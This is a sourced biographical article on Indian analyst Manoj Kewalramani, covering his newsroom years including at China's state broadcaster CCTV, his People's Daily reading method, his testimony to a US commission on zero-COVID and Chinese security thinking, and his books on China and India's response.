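# Manoj Kewalramani: career, writings on China and work on artificial intelligence

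## Journalism in India and at China's state broadcaster

Manoj Kewalramani is an Indian analyst of Chinese politics and foreign policy. According to his staff profile, *Manoj Kewalramani*, he chairs the Geostrategy Programme at the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public policy research and teaching in Bengaluru. He has written three books on China and a daily newsletter on the Communist Party's newspaper. He came to research late, having worked mostly in newsrooms until 2017, including about three years at China's state broadcaster.

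Nearly all the detail about those years comes from Kewalramani himself. He gave the fullest account in 2021 in *The China Dude Is in the House*, episode 231 of Amit Varma's long-form interview podcast *The Seen and the Unseen*. Some of the events he recalled were almost twenty years old, and he was vague about dates. Outside evidence exists for only a few of the events he describes, and the best of it concerns how the broadcaster covered Hong Kong in 2014.

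### A degree in Britain and the first jobs

Kewalramani was born in Kuwait City and grew up mostly in Mumbai, where he went to a commerce college that he says he barely attended. He then planned to take an MBA in the United States with a few credits in international relations, because the September 2001 attacks had made the subject look interesting. The US refused him a visa. British master's courses lasted only a year and some still had places, so in September 2002 he began one in international relations, at a university he does not name. By the end of the first term he was spending his holidays in the library. He wrote his dissertation on the American role in the Kashmir conflict between India and Pakistan, and went to Delhi to talk to Indian diplomats and to staff at the US and Pakistani embassies.

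Kewalramani considered a doctorate but decided he needed a job first. After briefly trying acting, he worked for three months as a sub-editor at On Track Suburbs, a local paper in suburban Mumbai. He gives no date for this job, but says his steady work in journalism began in about 2005 or 2006. He got the post because his English was good. The people who really ran the paper ranked below him, including the crime reporter who brought in most of the news, and he says he learned there how much depends on reporting from the field.

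The following year he joined the website of NDTV, a large Indian television news company, in Delhi. Web staff had the lowest status in the profession at the time and mainly repackaged the television reporters' work. Around midnight one night in his first six months, he and a colleague had to post a clip from an interview with Pervez Musharraf, then president of Pakistan, which was to air the next morning. Musharraf had offered to give up his country's claim to Kashmir if India accepted a four-point plan. The website limited the length of headlines and neither of them knew how to change the code, so they wrote a headline that left out the condition. It caused "a bit of a crisis" the next day. Kewalramani expected to lose his job for about twelve hours, until senior managers let it go as a mistake.

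He went from NDTV to NewsX, an Indian news channel, and then to India Today for what he calls a very brief period. He does not give dates for his time at NewsX or India Today. He worked mainly at the desk in all of these jobs, arranging things for reporters in the field and seldom going out himself.

By 2011 he was fed up with journalism and moved to China as a trader. He had spent a month there around 2005 or 2006, when Beijing was counting down to the 2008 Olympics. Students in the city who wanted to practise their English had talked to him about politics and religion much more freely than he expected. This time he spent two years travelling, doing some freelance writing and running his business, which he says he was terrible at. His work took him to factories ranging from high-end plants that supplied Europe and the United States to workshops in bungalows. He learned enough Mandarin to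 hold a basic conversation or crack a joke, but said in 2021 that he still had a lot to learn.

### Building a digital newsroom in Beijing

In 2013 he joined CCTV (China Central Television), the national state broadcaster. In China's party-state, the Communist Party directs the organs of the state, so editors at CCTV answer to a political hierarchy as well as to an audience. CCTV's English news service was small compared with its Mandarin service. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the English service was called CCTV-9, then CCTV News, then CGTN (China Global Television Network), and notes its stated aim of one day rivalling the BBC and CNN. Kewalramani and his interviewers often use "CGTN" for the whole period, although the service took that name only around the time he left or later.

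CCTV wanted Kewalramani for his English and his ability to build a digital newsroom, a desk that would publish the channel's news online and on social platforms such as Facebook and Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. He wanted a steady, well-paid job and to see from the inside how the system worked. He calls this a bargain, and says it took him only a few months to see that he would do no interesting journalism there. In a later interview with Jonathan Landreth, in *How to read the People's Daily*, he gave his title as digital media editor. He edited English copy and sometimes made the editorial decision on international stories, but had no say over domestic news.

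Each morning he went through the day's priorities and the foreign press's coverage of China with the senior editors of the English service. Nobody told him to leave out the critical parts. Even on 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square, he could report that the rest of the world was covering the date and argue that CCTV should too. The editors heard him out and went on with the meeting, so an observer would have heard no censorship. After a while he stopped bringing it up because he was never going to win.

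How much a foreigner could get away with saying also depended on where he came from. Kewalramani describes a ranking that affected pay as well, with white staff at the top and South Asians and Arabs on other grades.

### Waiting for the line

For most stories, if Xinhua, the state news agency, had carried something, the English desk could develop it until somebody withdrew permission. Xinhua served as the benchmark because it reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. Kewalramani described the wider arrangement to Andrew Peaple (2022), in *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily*, as "command-communication", in which the Party's newspaper takes a position, Xinhua repeats it, and other outlets rework it for their own audiences. The weakness of this arrangement is that newsrooms further down have nothing to repeat when something large happens and the leadership has not yet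 decided what to say.

This is how he explains CCTV's coverage of Hong Kong in 2014, when demonstrators occupied central districts of the city to demand a free choice of its leader. He argued loudly with his editors about the channel's silence, telling them that CCTV was entitled to its spin but should at least start covering the story. He told The Seen and the Unseen that the silence lasted between a couple of days and a week or so, and told Landreth that it lasted "for the longest time". When reports appeared, they concentrated on disruption, such as taxi drivers' lost business, and on the protesters' supposed inspiration from the West. Kewalramani asked for some explanation of why people were protesting. He was told that the Western press covered the protesters, CCTV would cover the other side, and together this made for balance. He thought this was a cop-out, and did not think the person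 who said it believed it either.

He inferred this explanation for the delay later, after studying the system as a researcher, and he does not report that anyone said at the time that a line was missing. There is better evidence about the coverage itself. Vivien Marsh's *Small acts of journalism* draws on about thirty interviews with employees of CCTV's English news, conducted over the three years to May 2017, and on her comparison of the channel's output with BBC World News.

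Marsh, a former BBC journalist, found that CCTV's Hong Kong coverage began without any video of the protest camps and blamed the demonstrators for losses in tourism and commerce, which matches what Kewalramani remembers. As the occupation went on, however, CCTV's reporters interviewed anti-government protesters, walked through the camps on camera and used wide shots that showed how big they were. The coverage still favoured Beijing overall, but it was more inclusive than many observers had expected. Kewalramani leaves out this later stage. Marsh does not name her interviewees, so he could have been one of them, but her description of what went on air does not depend on whether he was.

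The clearest case of censorship he recalls came during the "two sessions", the yearly March meetings of China's parliament and its advisory body. CCTV wanted to offer something on its digital platforms that was not already on television, so it invited ministry spokespeople to answer questions from Weibo and Facebook users. The event was meant to publicise the government, and it was not fully live, since staff vetted the questions. When a spokesman for the national health authority took part, Kewalramani's team typed up his answers as he spoke and posted them on Facebook. A censor stood behind Kewalramani, objected to particular words, and had the sentence deleted. Kewalramani does not give the year or say which words the censor objected to.

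CCTV also broadcast confessions by people in detention and asked its English service to carry them. Kewalramani remembers objecting that they did not belong on his platform. He says such conversations began to wear on him, but does not say whether he ever kept a confession off the platform.

Pushing against editorial limits sometimes worked. When the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2015, the team was told to report the ruling but not go into the subject. It had rained in Beijing that day, and a colleague had photographed a rainbow. The team posted the picture on the channel's Weibo account with a line saying there was a rainbow over the city, and a large discussion followed. They then apologised to the editors and showed them the response. CCTV cared about its reach even though it was a state broadcaster, and Kewalramani says the numbers made the editors more willing to consider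 a conversation about gay rights in China. Marsh calls this kind of thing "small acts of journalism", meaning work inside the system that goes as far as experience suggests it can. She distinguishes it from resistance, which seems right from Kewalramani's account. He admired his Chinese colleagues for knowing which fights to pick, and thought Indian journalists had given in more easily under less than half the pressure.

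Kewalramani said of his own job at CCTV, "this is not journalism". Many of Marsh's interviewees, by contrast, described themselves as professionals, and some insisted that they worked just as they had for earlier employers. Location may explain part of the difference. Kewalramani worked in Beijing, which Marsh found more constrained than CCTV's other English newsrooms in Washington and Nairobi.

### An early stage of discourse power

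Kewalramani later came to see the live question sessions and the rest of the digital work as part of a larger effort to build what he calls discourse power, a state's ability to get its own account of events accepted and to set the terms of debate. A government with plenty of it can, for example, have a protest described abroad as a public-order problem before anyone asks what the protesters want. In his view, the leadership had decided that it needed tools for this, and CCTV was building some of them while he worked there between 2013 and 2016. At the time he saw the work only as an interesting experience. He formed this interpretation during his years as an analyst and develops it in his first book, on China's conduct during the pandemic.

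Others have read the broadcaster's expansion in much the same way. A commentary in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *china global television network* treats the launch of CGTN as the latest push to build an international broadcasting infrastructure through which China can spread its messages and "flex" its discourse power. The intention therefore seems fairly well established, but Kewalramani's memories of the newsroom can't show whether foreign audiences accepted the broadcaster's account. Marsh was doubtful in 2017. The Beijing, Nairobi and Washington operations were sending out different messages, and one employee told her that the news was all true but gave only one side of the story. The U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *China's International Media Footprint* (2025), which features Maria Repnikova on Chinese state media abroad, includes a similar complaint that big stories about China's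 own problems rarely appear. A channel with these gaps can reach many people without being believed about China.

### Leaving Beijing, and the WION desk

Going by the dates he gave Landreth, he left in 2016, partly for private reasons. His job was also shrinking, and he disagreed with more and more of what it involved. Foreign staff had never had much editorial discretion, but he had felt that editors took his advice on many things. Over his last years there, the organisation steadily took that influence away, which he connects to a general tightening of politics in China. The televised confessions also contributed to his decision to leave. He told his editor-in-chief, whom he liked and often fought with, that he would only fight with her more if he stayed. She offered him a month off to think it over, but he said a month would not change anything and served out his notice. He still speaks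 well of how CCTV treated him.

After returning to India, he joined WION, a new English-language channel that aimed to cover world news for a global audience. He ran its assignment desk, which decides where reporters go and what they file. He stayed for between a year and a year and a half, roughly from 2016 into 2017, though he gives no exact dates. His strongest memory is of managing an Italian reporter embedded with Kurdish fighters in Iraq. They spoke at three or four in the morning, Indian time, and both had to agree before the reporter could join a raid. Kewalramani says he sometimes refused because a raid was too dangerous, and at other times because he needed the reporter on air at ten. Even a month of excellent fieldwork was of little use to a new channel if viewers never saw that it had someone there.

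He had also hoped to use WION to give Indian viewers original reporting on China, but found that the channel had other priorities. He left without another job after its editorial direction changed. That summer, Indian and Chinese troops faced each other at Doklam, a disputed Himalayan plateau, and Indian interest in China rose sharply. By his count, only three or four Indian journalists were working in China, and much of what Indians read about the country came from the news agencies Reuters or AFP.

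Kewalramani does not count himself among the Indian journalists in China, even for the years he lived in Beijing. He told The Seen and the Unseen that those journalists were the correspondents of the Indian news agencies and of papers such as The Hindu and the Hindustan Times, while he was an employee of CCTV. The NASSCOM Product Conclave's *Manoj Kewalramani*, a speaker's profile from a 2018 technology conference, credits him with 11 years as a journalist in India and China, during which he helped set up digital newsrooms and train young journalists. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Manoj Kewalramani*, prepared for a body that advises the US Congress, gives "over a decade". Counting from 2005 or 2006, the 11 years seem to include the two he spent trading and writing freelance. Neither profile mentions that his Chinese employer was the state broadcaster, although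 his three years there are the part of his newsroom career most relevant to his later work.

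## Research roles at Takshashila and the daily reading of the People's Daily

Kewalramani knew Takshashila before he worked there. He wrote for Pragati, an Indian policy magazine, in 2009 and 2010, and took a Takshashila course while in Beijing in 2014, so he was slightly acquainted with Nitin Pai, Takshashila's co-founder. In 2017, after leaving WION, he was trying to put together an introductory course on China. Takshashila was starting a one-month China course because of the Doklam standoff, and he joined it as a student. He told The Seen and the Unseen that Pai messaged him on the first day to ask whether he was still in China, and then said that Takshashila wanted to do something on the country.

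The first result was a weekly newsletter, Eye on China, which Pai told Kewalramani to keep going whatever the quality. Kewalramani wrote each Friday's issue from Delhi, and on Thursdays he briefed Takshashila's staff by phone while they ate lunch. On one of the first calls, Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general who directed strategic studies at Takshashila, asked how India could counter the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Kewalramani said he had no idea. After two or three months of newsletters, he could answer such questions with some confidence.

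He then took a full-time post to set up a China research unit. The head of research, Pranay Kotasthane, soon asked him for a paper, and Kewalramani replied that as a television and digital journalist he could not stay with a story for more than eight hours. He took about six months to get used to slower work. He never wanted to become a narrow specialist, and said he was happy to be "a parasite" on other people's answers to narrow questions, using them to work on broad ones such as how India should deal with China's rise.

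Kewalramani most likely joined Takshashila's full-time staff in the first half of 2018, although he says that he stuck to journalism until he moved there in 2017. He also says that the newsletter began three to six months after the Doklam course and that the job came a few months after the newsletter. The standoff ended in August 2017, which would put the job in 2018. In 2021 he said he had spent three years in the organisation, which also fits that date. In 2017 he was probably working with Takshashila from outside.

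### Titles and outside posts

By about 2021, when his first book came out, Kewalramani headed the China Studies Programme and chaired the Indo-Pacific Research Programme, according to a speaker's biography at ISB, an Indian business school. Takshashila had added the Indo-Pacific programme to extend the China unit's work to practical questions, such as how India and its partners could make supply chains more resilient. Biographies for his appearances before a US commission in 2022 and 2024 list him as fellow for China studies and chair of the Indo-Pacific Studies Programme. He now chairs the Geostrategy Programme.

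His staff profile at the Takshashila Institution lists four past posts elsewhere. He was a non-resident senior associate of the Freeman Chair in China Studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, from October 2021 to March 2026. He was also a visiting senior fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore from November 2023 to February 2024, and a senior associate fellow at MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, in 2025. In November 2025 he was a visiting senior fellow at RSIS, a school of international studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He also hosts The Great Power Show, a podcast on international relations.

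### Reading the paper from front to back

Before the spring of 2020, Kewalramani had only occasionally skimmed the People's Daily. He began reading it regularly as Wuhan, the first city to go into lockdown, was reopening, because he planned to write a book and wanted to know what the Party was telling itself about the pandemic. He posted summaries on a blog, which grew into his weekday newsletter, Tracking People's Daily. Eye on China moved to Sundays to make room for it. In 2023 he told Landreth that the daily reading took him about two and a half hours, starting early in the morning.

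The paper's intended readers are cadres, the officials and members through whom the Party governs. Kewalramani told Peaple that the Party needs to tell nearly 100 million people what it expects of them. He compared the paper to a company's internal messages, in which managers repeat goals and codes of conduct until the staff absorb them. He never had a serious conversation with anyone in China who found the paper relevant to daily life. He does not think this matters much, since its line reaches people through other outlets.

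The vagueness of the prose is also useful. When Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, calls for "high quality development" without defining it, local officials have room to experiment, and nobody can easily blame Xi if an experiment fails.

Kewalramani goes through the whole paper, which follows a fairly fixed order. The front page reports what the top leaders, especially Xi, have been doing. Domestic economic stories usually come next, then foreign affairs, then more domestic news. A page of theoretical articles follows. These are mostly dry, and their writers sometimes interpret a new policy or slogan. World news comes towards the end, and he says it is the only section with bad news, such as inflation in Britain or misery in the United States.

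He notes when a slogan first appears in the paper, how often writers repeat it, whether they explain it or merely mention it, and in which contexts it disappears. He also looks for problems that the paper reports only through the official response to them. During the 2022 Shanghai lockdown, the paper ran no stories about residents running short of food, but it did run stories about policies to prevent shortages. After a flood, he may learn of the damage from a report that the government has compensated the victims. He then compares what he has read with economic data and the work of foreign correspondents in China.

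Omissions are harder to interpret. The newsletter sometimes covers an event that the paper left out, and Kewalramani tries to work out whether the editors lacked space or the Party wanted to keep it quiet. He told Landreth that the paper hardly ever mentions India, which he takes as a sign of India's low standing with Beijing. But he also says it rarely mentions Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, so scarce coverage alone is weak evidence of low standing.

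The daily reading sometimes makes a phrase look less alarming. In his 2021 speech for the Party's centenary, Xi used an expression that was translated using the words broken heads and bleeding skulls, and media around the world took it as talk of conflict. Kewalramani considers it a colloquial phrase meant to stir the audience, not a sign that conflict was near.

### "Common prosperity"

His best worked example, from the May 2022 interview with Peaple, is "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The phrase became prominent in August and September 2021. Writers soon published articles ruling out some meanings, particularly redistribution, but struggled to define the phrase. Kewalramani thinks they were unsure what Xi intended and which policies would follow.

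The explanations became firmer by December, when the leadership held its annual economic conference. China would not pursue aggressive redistribution, and the writers were especially harsh about welfare states, which they associated with overspending and laziness.

After that, the phrase "common prosperity" faded. Li Keqiang, then premier, used it only once, and indirectly, in his 2022 report to China's parliament. On the day of the interview, the paper carried an article by the secretary of the trade union federation, who used the phrase twice and gave no details. Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had made common prosperity a lower priority.

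Anyone can check the fading by comparing the paper's articles from the two periods. His other conclusion, that policymakers had been having a serious debate, is harder to establish, because writers who have to explain a slogan their leader has left vague could produce the same series of clarifications even if policymakers agreed. Kewalramani said he recognised the debate only in hindsight, and that in two years of close reading he had found it very difficult to tell when there was a debate.

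The China Media Project, which studies the Party's language, also tracks slogans in the *People's Daily*. Its *China's Political Discourse December 2022* sorts phrases into six tiers by the number of articles that contain them. This method is easier to repeat than Kewalramani's reading and depends less on one person's judgement. But an article that uses "common prosperity" twice in passing counts as much as one that defines it, and Kewalramani's conclusion in May 2022 was based on that difference.

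### Zero-COVID as a test

In the same interview, Kewalramani cited China's pandemic policy as a case where reading the paper gave people an advantage. Western reporters had written about a debate in China between living with the virus and keeping the lockdowns. He said anyone who read the People's Daily consistently would have known "from very early on" that the policy would not change, because the leadership had made it a political imperative.

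In his written *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (August 2022), Kewalramani argued that China's zero-COVID policy no longer meant zero infections. For two years, officials had lifted restrictions only after an outbreak had ended completely. In early May 2022, Shanghai officials announced that a district had basically curbed transmission once new daily infections stayed below one in 100,000 residents for three days. Later they seemed to require only that new infections were falling and that none had appeared outside quarantined areas for three days.

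This account partly undercuts what he had said in May. He acknowledged a "significant debate" over how the policy should evolve, and noted that Chinese scientists had discussed the change in public months before it became policy. The reporters who wrote about a debate were therefore right that there was one. The People's Daily was also late to spell out that the policy did not aim at zero infections. It did so in a commentary of 14 July, more than two months after Shanghai's officials had begun to work on that basis.

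He expected officials to relax the definition further after the 20th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting due that autumn, unless a more dangerous variant appeared. He thought some elements would probably last in any case, because the government had built so much testing infrastructure. In his recommendations he wrote, with fewer qualifications, that the policy was "likely to persist for the foreseeable future" and that Congress should work to make American supply chains more resilient. He also proposed a pandemic research hub and a network for sharing public health intelligence within the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia).

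He based the forecast on what he called faith, fear and fruits. Faith meant officials' belief in Xi and his ideas, and fear meant the consequences of opposing him. Fruits were the results, such as growth and security, with which the Party justifies its rule. Kewalramani thought faith and fear secured the zero-COVID policy, but that arguments over its results would continue. He warned against treating Li Keqiang's greater emphasis on the economy as a real challenge to Xi. He admitted that he could not tell from officials' lavish published praise of Xi whether they believed it, since frightened officials would write much the same thing.

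In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. The Wall Street Journal quoted Kewalramani's newsletter on a restatement of Xi's personal link to the policy. He took the restatement to mean that there was "no wavering from the broad policy for the moment". The Takshashila Institution's *Tracking People’s Daily by Manoj Kewalramani quoted in The Wall Street Journal* reproduces the passage.

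On 7 December the State Council abandoned the policy. It ended compulsory mass testing and allowed people with mild infections to stay at home, calling the changes an "optimization" of existing measures.

Kewalramani was right that the policy would outlast the Party Congress and that some relaxation would follow. But he expected a looser form of zero-COVID, and the government abandoned the policy entirely four months after he told Congress to plan for it to continue. If economic damage and public anger drove the decision, results counted for more than faith and fear. His framework allowed for that, but his forecast gave it too little weight.

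A closer reading of the People's Daily might have alerted a careful reader to the policy change, but only a few days early. The China Media Project lists 16 commentaries that the paper published that December under the name Zhong Yin, a pen name that signals the leadership's view. From 2 to 4 December, their headlines shifted to building consensus, meeting people's basic needs and vaccinating vulnerable groups, but the north-eastern city of Jinzhou had already dropped its restrictions on 2 December. "Optimize" first appeared in a headline on 9 December, two days after the State Council's notice. Counting phrases would not have helped, because "epidemic prevention and control" rose into the project's top tier in the same month that the government dismantled the controls.

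Xinhua later presented the reversal as a coordinated shift that had begun well before the protests, according to Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The People's Daily was a poor guide to when the policy would end, whether because its editors left out the planning or because the leadership was improvising and there was little planning to report.

Kewalramani had given a similar warning in May. He told Peaple that predicting when a policy action will come is "really, really difficult". When the government cracked down on online education in 2021, investment bank analysts went back to Xi's old speeches, and many people then argued that a remark from 2014 had made the crackdown predictable. Kewalramani was not persuaded, because Xi "says a lot of things".

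Another witness at the August hearing, Yanzhong Huang, relied much less on the Party's language. Huang, a global health specialist at Seton Hall University, submitted a statement on vaccination and hospital capacity, printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022* (2022). More than 27 million people over 60 were unvaccinated, and China had only about a tenth as many intensive care beds per person as the United States. Huang called the position a Catch-22 because leaving zero-COVID safely required vaccinating the elderly, but the policy's success had made vaccination seem less urgent. His evidence did not give a date for the exit either, but it explained why the exit would be so dangerous. Hospitals in Beijing and other large cities were overcrowded within weeks of the reversal. Kewalramani's testimony included some of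 the same vaccination figures, but mainly to explain why the leadership was afraid to relax the policy.

Robert Delaney of the South China Morning Post reported that many of the 12 commissioners doubted China's official figures on its economy and on COVID-19. Kewalramani agreed that the official death toll, 5,226 in late July, was probably a serious undercount. He can still learn from the People's Daily when its figures are false, because he reads it mainly to find out what China's leaders want their officials to believe and do. He also argued that in Leninist systems a party's ideology shapes how officials govern at every level, so outsiders should not dismiss it as rhetoric. That is a good reason to read the paper for the party's priorities, but not to rely on it for the number of deaths.

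### The 2024 testimony

Kewalramani testified again before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 13 June 2024, by video link, on how the Party sees its own security. The subject suited his method better because the commission wanted to know how the leaders' outlook had changed over several years. The transcript is in *Hearing on China’s Stockpiling and Mobilization Measures for Competition and Conflict* (2024).

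His main evidence was a comparison of Xi's speeches at two Party Congresses. In 2017 Xi told delegates that China was still in "an important period of strategic opportunity", with bright prospects and severe challenges. In 2022 he described a period in which opportunities coexisted with risks and challenges, and told the Party to prepare for "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms". In March 2023 Xi directly accused the United States of "all-round containment", which Kewalramani called a rare step. Kewalramani thought problems at home had contributed to Xi's darker view, but that the rivalry with Washington was the main cause. Cliff Sims, who co-chaired the hearing, put more weight on the Party's paranoia and its lack of confidence in its own legitimacy.

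As a result, Kewalramani argued, officials now have to consider national security in almost every policy field, from food and finance to the deep sea and AI. Xi also wants them to balance security against development, and they often cannot do both. The government pursues self-reliance, for example, while trying to attract foreign capital and talent, and businesses have suffered from the mixed messages.

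Kewalramani thought China's leadership was only partly on the defensive. Xi asks officials for "bottom-line thinking", which means deciding in advance what they must not give up, and for "extreme-case thinking", which means preparing for events that are hard to foresee. Kewalramani found that Chinese writers also recommend extreme-case thinking to work through the consequences of China's own assertive moves, for instance over Taiwan.

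His last point was about mobilisation. The Party calls the people "the basic force of national security", and it has expanded patriotic and security education to draw in everyone from scientists to private firms. Kewalramani thought this helped Xi personally, because the anti-corruption campaign had alienated much of the elite and Xi could compensate by appealing directly to the public. He said a hostile United States was "extremely useful" to that appeal. This makes the speeches less reliable as evidence of Xi's beliefs, since he might exaggerate his belief in containment because talking about it benefits him. The security laws and education campaigns are firmer evidence, because they show the leadership acting on the darker view whatever Xi privately thinks.

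Kewalramani recommended that Congress fund sustained study of China's changing red lines, especially over Taiwan and territorial and maritime disputes, and support talks with allies about how China escalates and manages conflicts. He also called for US policy to make student exchanges and tourism easier, arguing that measures that alienate ordinary Chinese people strengthen the Party's story at home.

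## Books on China's conduct and India's response

Kewalramani's main works outside technology are a book on how China's leaders handled the pandemic, a short study of the international norms they promote, and two works on what India should do about China. The first two mostly explain China's conduct, and India's policy became the main subject of these works only in 2024.

### Smokeless War

Bloomsbury India published Kewalramani's *Smokeless War* in 2021. In April 2020, as Wuhan was reopening and much of the world was shutting down, he had read an article in The Economist that asked whether China was winning. He told The Seen and the Unseen that he began to wonder who "China" was in that question and what winning would mean. In May he wrote a chapter about Xi and other leaders publicly mourning the dead, which he saw as political theatre, and then looked for a publisher. He finished the book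 about a month late, partly because he wanted to cover the American election.

He drew on his newsletters, Chinese media and academic research on Chinese politics. One idea he took from the research is "fragmented authoritarianism", which helps to explain why the leadership hears bad news late. Local officials know their superiors will judge them on growth and stability, and they know they will soon move to another post, so they hide problems and leave them to their successors.

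Kewalramani does not excuse the central leadership on these grounds. In February 2020, officials announced that Xi had taken control of the response at a meeting on 7 January. Wuhan went into lockdown only on 23 January, and in the meantime local officials held large New Year banquets. Kewalramani argues that either Xi knew on 7 January and was partly at fault for the delay, or the February announcement was false. He suspects that officials rewrote the record.

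He is less sure why Chinese journalists and social media users could report on the chaos in Wuhan's hospitals for a week or ten days. The censors may have been away for the New Year, or the central government may have been using the complaints to monitor local officials. He prefers the second explanation but calls it a hunch. The censors then deleted many of the reports, and police detained citizen journalists. State media turned to stories about ordinary people, such as a truck driver delivering a component for a new hospital. Kewalramani cites Repnikova's research and argues that people who tell and share such stories become collaborators in the propaganda.

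He also credits the government with containing the virus. During an outbreak in Beijing in June 2020, officials had about 3.2 million people tested while the city had only 256 infections, and by 7 July it was reporting no new cases. But he finished writing in late November 2020, two years before the government abandoned this approach, so the book could not cover the harm the approach later caused.

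China's diplomacy went worse. Officials publicised shipments of masks, treated criticism of the Party as racism, and in some countries insulted their hosts. Kewalramani considers this conduct self-defeating for China but rational for the diplomats, whose aggression pleased their superiors and nationalists at home.

On the economy, the book argues that the government helped businesses more than households during the recovery. *China's changing Party line*, Bhattacharjee's review for Business Standard, quotes the book on Li Keqiang's admission that 600 million people had monthly incomes of barely 1,000 yuan. Kewalramani thought fixing this would require structural reform and a shift in political power. Bhattacharjee extended the argument to suggest a reason for Xi's 2021 crackdown on technology companies, which the book did not predict. In the reviewer's view, the crackdown would please poorer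 people without giving up any of the Party's power.

In the last chapter, Kewalramani expected a long contest but not a conventional Cold War, because the world economy depended too much on China. He thought governments would try to reduce their dependence in critical sectors such as pharmaceuticals. India bought 75 to 80 per cent of its active pharmaceutical ingredients from China. He told The Seen and the Unseen that Xi's biggest failure was convincing other governments that they needed to reduce their dependence.

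Bhattacharjee found the book insightful, though the events in it already seemed distant. Joshi, in *Manoj Kewalramani's 'Smokeless War' offers insights into CPC working*, praised its heavy use of Chinese sources but complained that it had no index. He also called the subtitle, *China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance*, "somewhat misleading", because the book is more an examination of the Party's internal workings. This criticism seems fair, since Kewalramani himself said in the podcast interview that China pursues discourse power so that the Party's system can exist without pressure from the West, which is a more modest aim than dominance.

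### China as a maker of norms

In January 2024 the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute published Kewalramani's *China as a Rising Norm Entrepreneur*, a 38-page study that grew out of Kewalramani's *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2023). A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and a norm entrepreneur is a state that tries to change such expectations through advocacy, persuasion or the example of its own experience. If enough states accept the new norm, others follow, and eventually states take it for granted.

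Kewalramani thinks China wants authority, which he distinguishes from power. A powerful state can get its way against opposition, but a state with authority also has legitimacy, so it can exercise power without others seeing it as coercion. Beijing offers the general idea of a "community of common destiny for mankind". Kewalramani traces the phrase to 2007, when it referred to people in mainland China and Taiwan. Hu Jintao used it in 2012 mainly to mean that countries depended on one another. Under his successor, Xi Jinping, it came to stand for a more active foreign policy.

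Xi has given the idea more content through three initiatives:

- He proposed the Global Development Initiative at the United Nations in September 2021. It calls for governments to give development priority and offers small projects in areas such as food security, vaccines and digital connectivity. By 2023 it had a pool of 100 projects covering 40 countries. Kewalramani sees it partly as a repair job after criticism of the Belt and Road Initiative, and partly as an attempt to rank development above civil and political rights.
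- The Global Security Initiative followed in April 2022. Its central principle is "indivisible security", the idea that no country's security can be separated from that of others, which Chinese officials use to argue against American alliances. Kewalramani expects more Chinese arms sales, police training and mediation, but doubts that Beijing would commit force to guarantee a peace deal.
- Xi launched the Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023. It asks countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and to let each interpret values such as democracy and freedom in its own way.

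Kewalramani is most critical of the third initiative. He says that it looks benign but that governments could use it to defend discriminatory customs as cultural heritage, to put the state's interests above the individual's, and to dismiss liberal rights as Western. He concludes that China is moving the norms of global governance in a "fundamentally illiberal direction".

Kewalramani has good evidence of China's intentions in speeches, policy papers and a 2023 law that makes the community of common destiny a goal of foreign policy. The evidence that other states have changed their minds is much weaker. Seventy countries had joined the development initiative's "Group of Friends" at the UN, but a government may join for the projects without accepting China's view of rights. Kewalramani notes that the security initiative had no such group, probably in part because developing countries were hesitant.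 By his own definition, he shows that China is trying to change norms but not that it has succeeded.

His advice to liberal democracies has the acronym RACE, which stands for remedy, acknowledge, compete and empower. He says they should fix their problems at home, admit that Chinese projects bring real benefits, and compete by offering investment, technology and open markets. They should also work with legislators, media and civil society in developing countries instead of lecturing their governments.

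### From the discussion paper to Taming the Dragon

Kewalramani's *Contours of a New Modus Vivendi with China* (2024) is about how India should respond to China. A modus vivendi is a working arrangement that lets rivals coexist without settling their dispute. He expects relations to stay volatile for three reasons. Both countries are rising, so their interests collide in more places. China has risen much faster, and its economy, nearly equal to India's in the early 1990s, is now more than five times as large. And Beijing sees India through its rivalry with the United States.

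Kewalramani thinks the two governments' aims look irreconcilable. Beijing wants India to accept Chinese primacy in Asia, and New Delhi wants China to accept an Asia with several major powers. He would leave this disagreement unsettled and concentrate on making India stronger and the relationship more predictable.

Kewalramani puts strength first because of how Chinese writers have seen India. Kang Youwei, a reformer who visited twice in the early 1900s, cited it as a warning of what disunity could do to a great civilisation. Many scholars today see India as a regional irritant or an instrument of American policy. Kewalramani concludes that India must become "a major power in the Chinese mind", and that rhetoric without capability will not achieve this. The goal is hard to measure, but he suggests looking for tangible changes in Chinese policy and ignoring changes of tone.

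According to the paper, dated October 2024, Modi and Xi had held no formal bilateral meeting since 2019. They held one in Kazan that month, after their governments agreed to disengage the last troops facing each other at close quarters in Ladakh, the Himalayan region where the two armies had clashed in 2020. Kewalramani's *Taming the Dragon*, which Rupa published on 10 March 2026, therefore deals with a cautious thaw. In it, he keeps the paper's goal and calls the strategy *atma-shakti*, or self-strengthening.

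Rupa lists Kewalramani as the only author, and he calls it "my new book" in his *Book Announcement*. But the endorsements he reproduces there refer to "fellow authors from the Takshashila Institution", "co-writers" and a "volume edited by" him. Yanamandra (2026) also cites him as editor in *Beyond Strategic Patience*, a review article in the Indian Public Policy Review. The book is almost certainly a collective work under his direction. Neither Rupa's description nor Yanamandra's article names the other writers, so it is unclear who wrote which chapters, and the 2024 paper is safer evidence of Kewalramani's own views on particular policies.

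### What atma-shakti would require

Under self-strengthening, unlike self-reliance, India would use foreign money, technology and partners to build its own capacity. In the 2024 paper, Kewalramani says this requires sustained growth and social stability. He wants better public services, more economic freedom and investment in infrastructure, education and science, and he warns against a turn towards redistribution or state control. He does not estimate the cost of this programme, which also includes a much larger defence budget.

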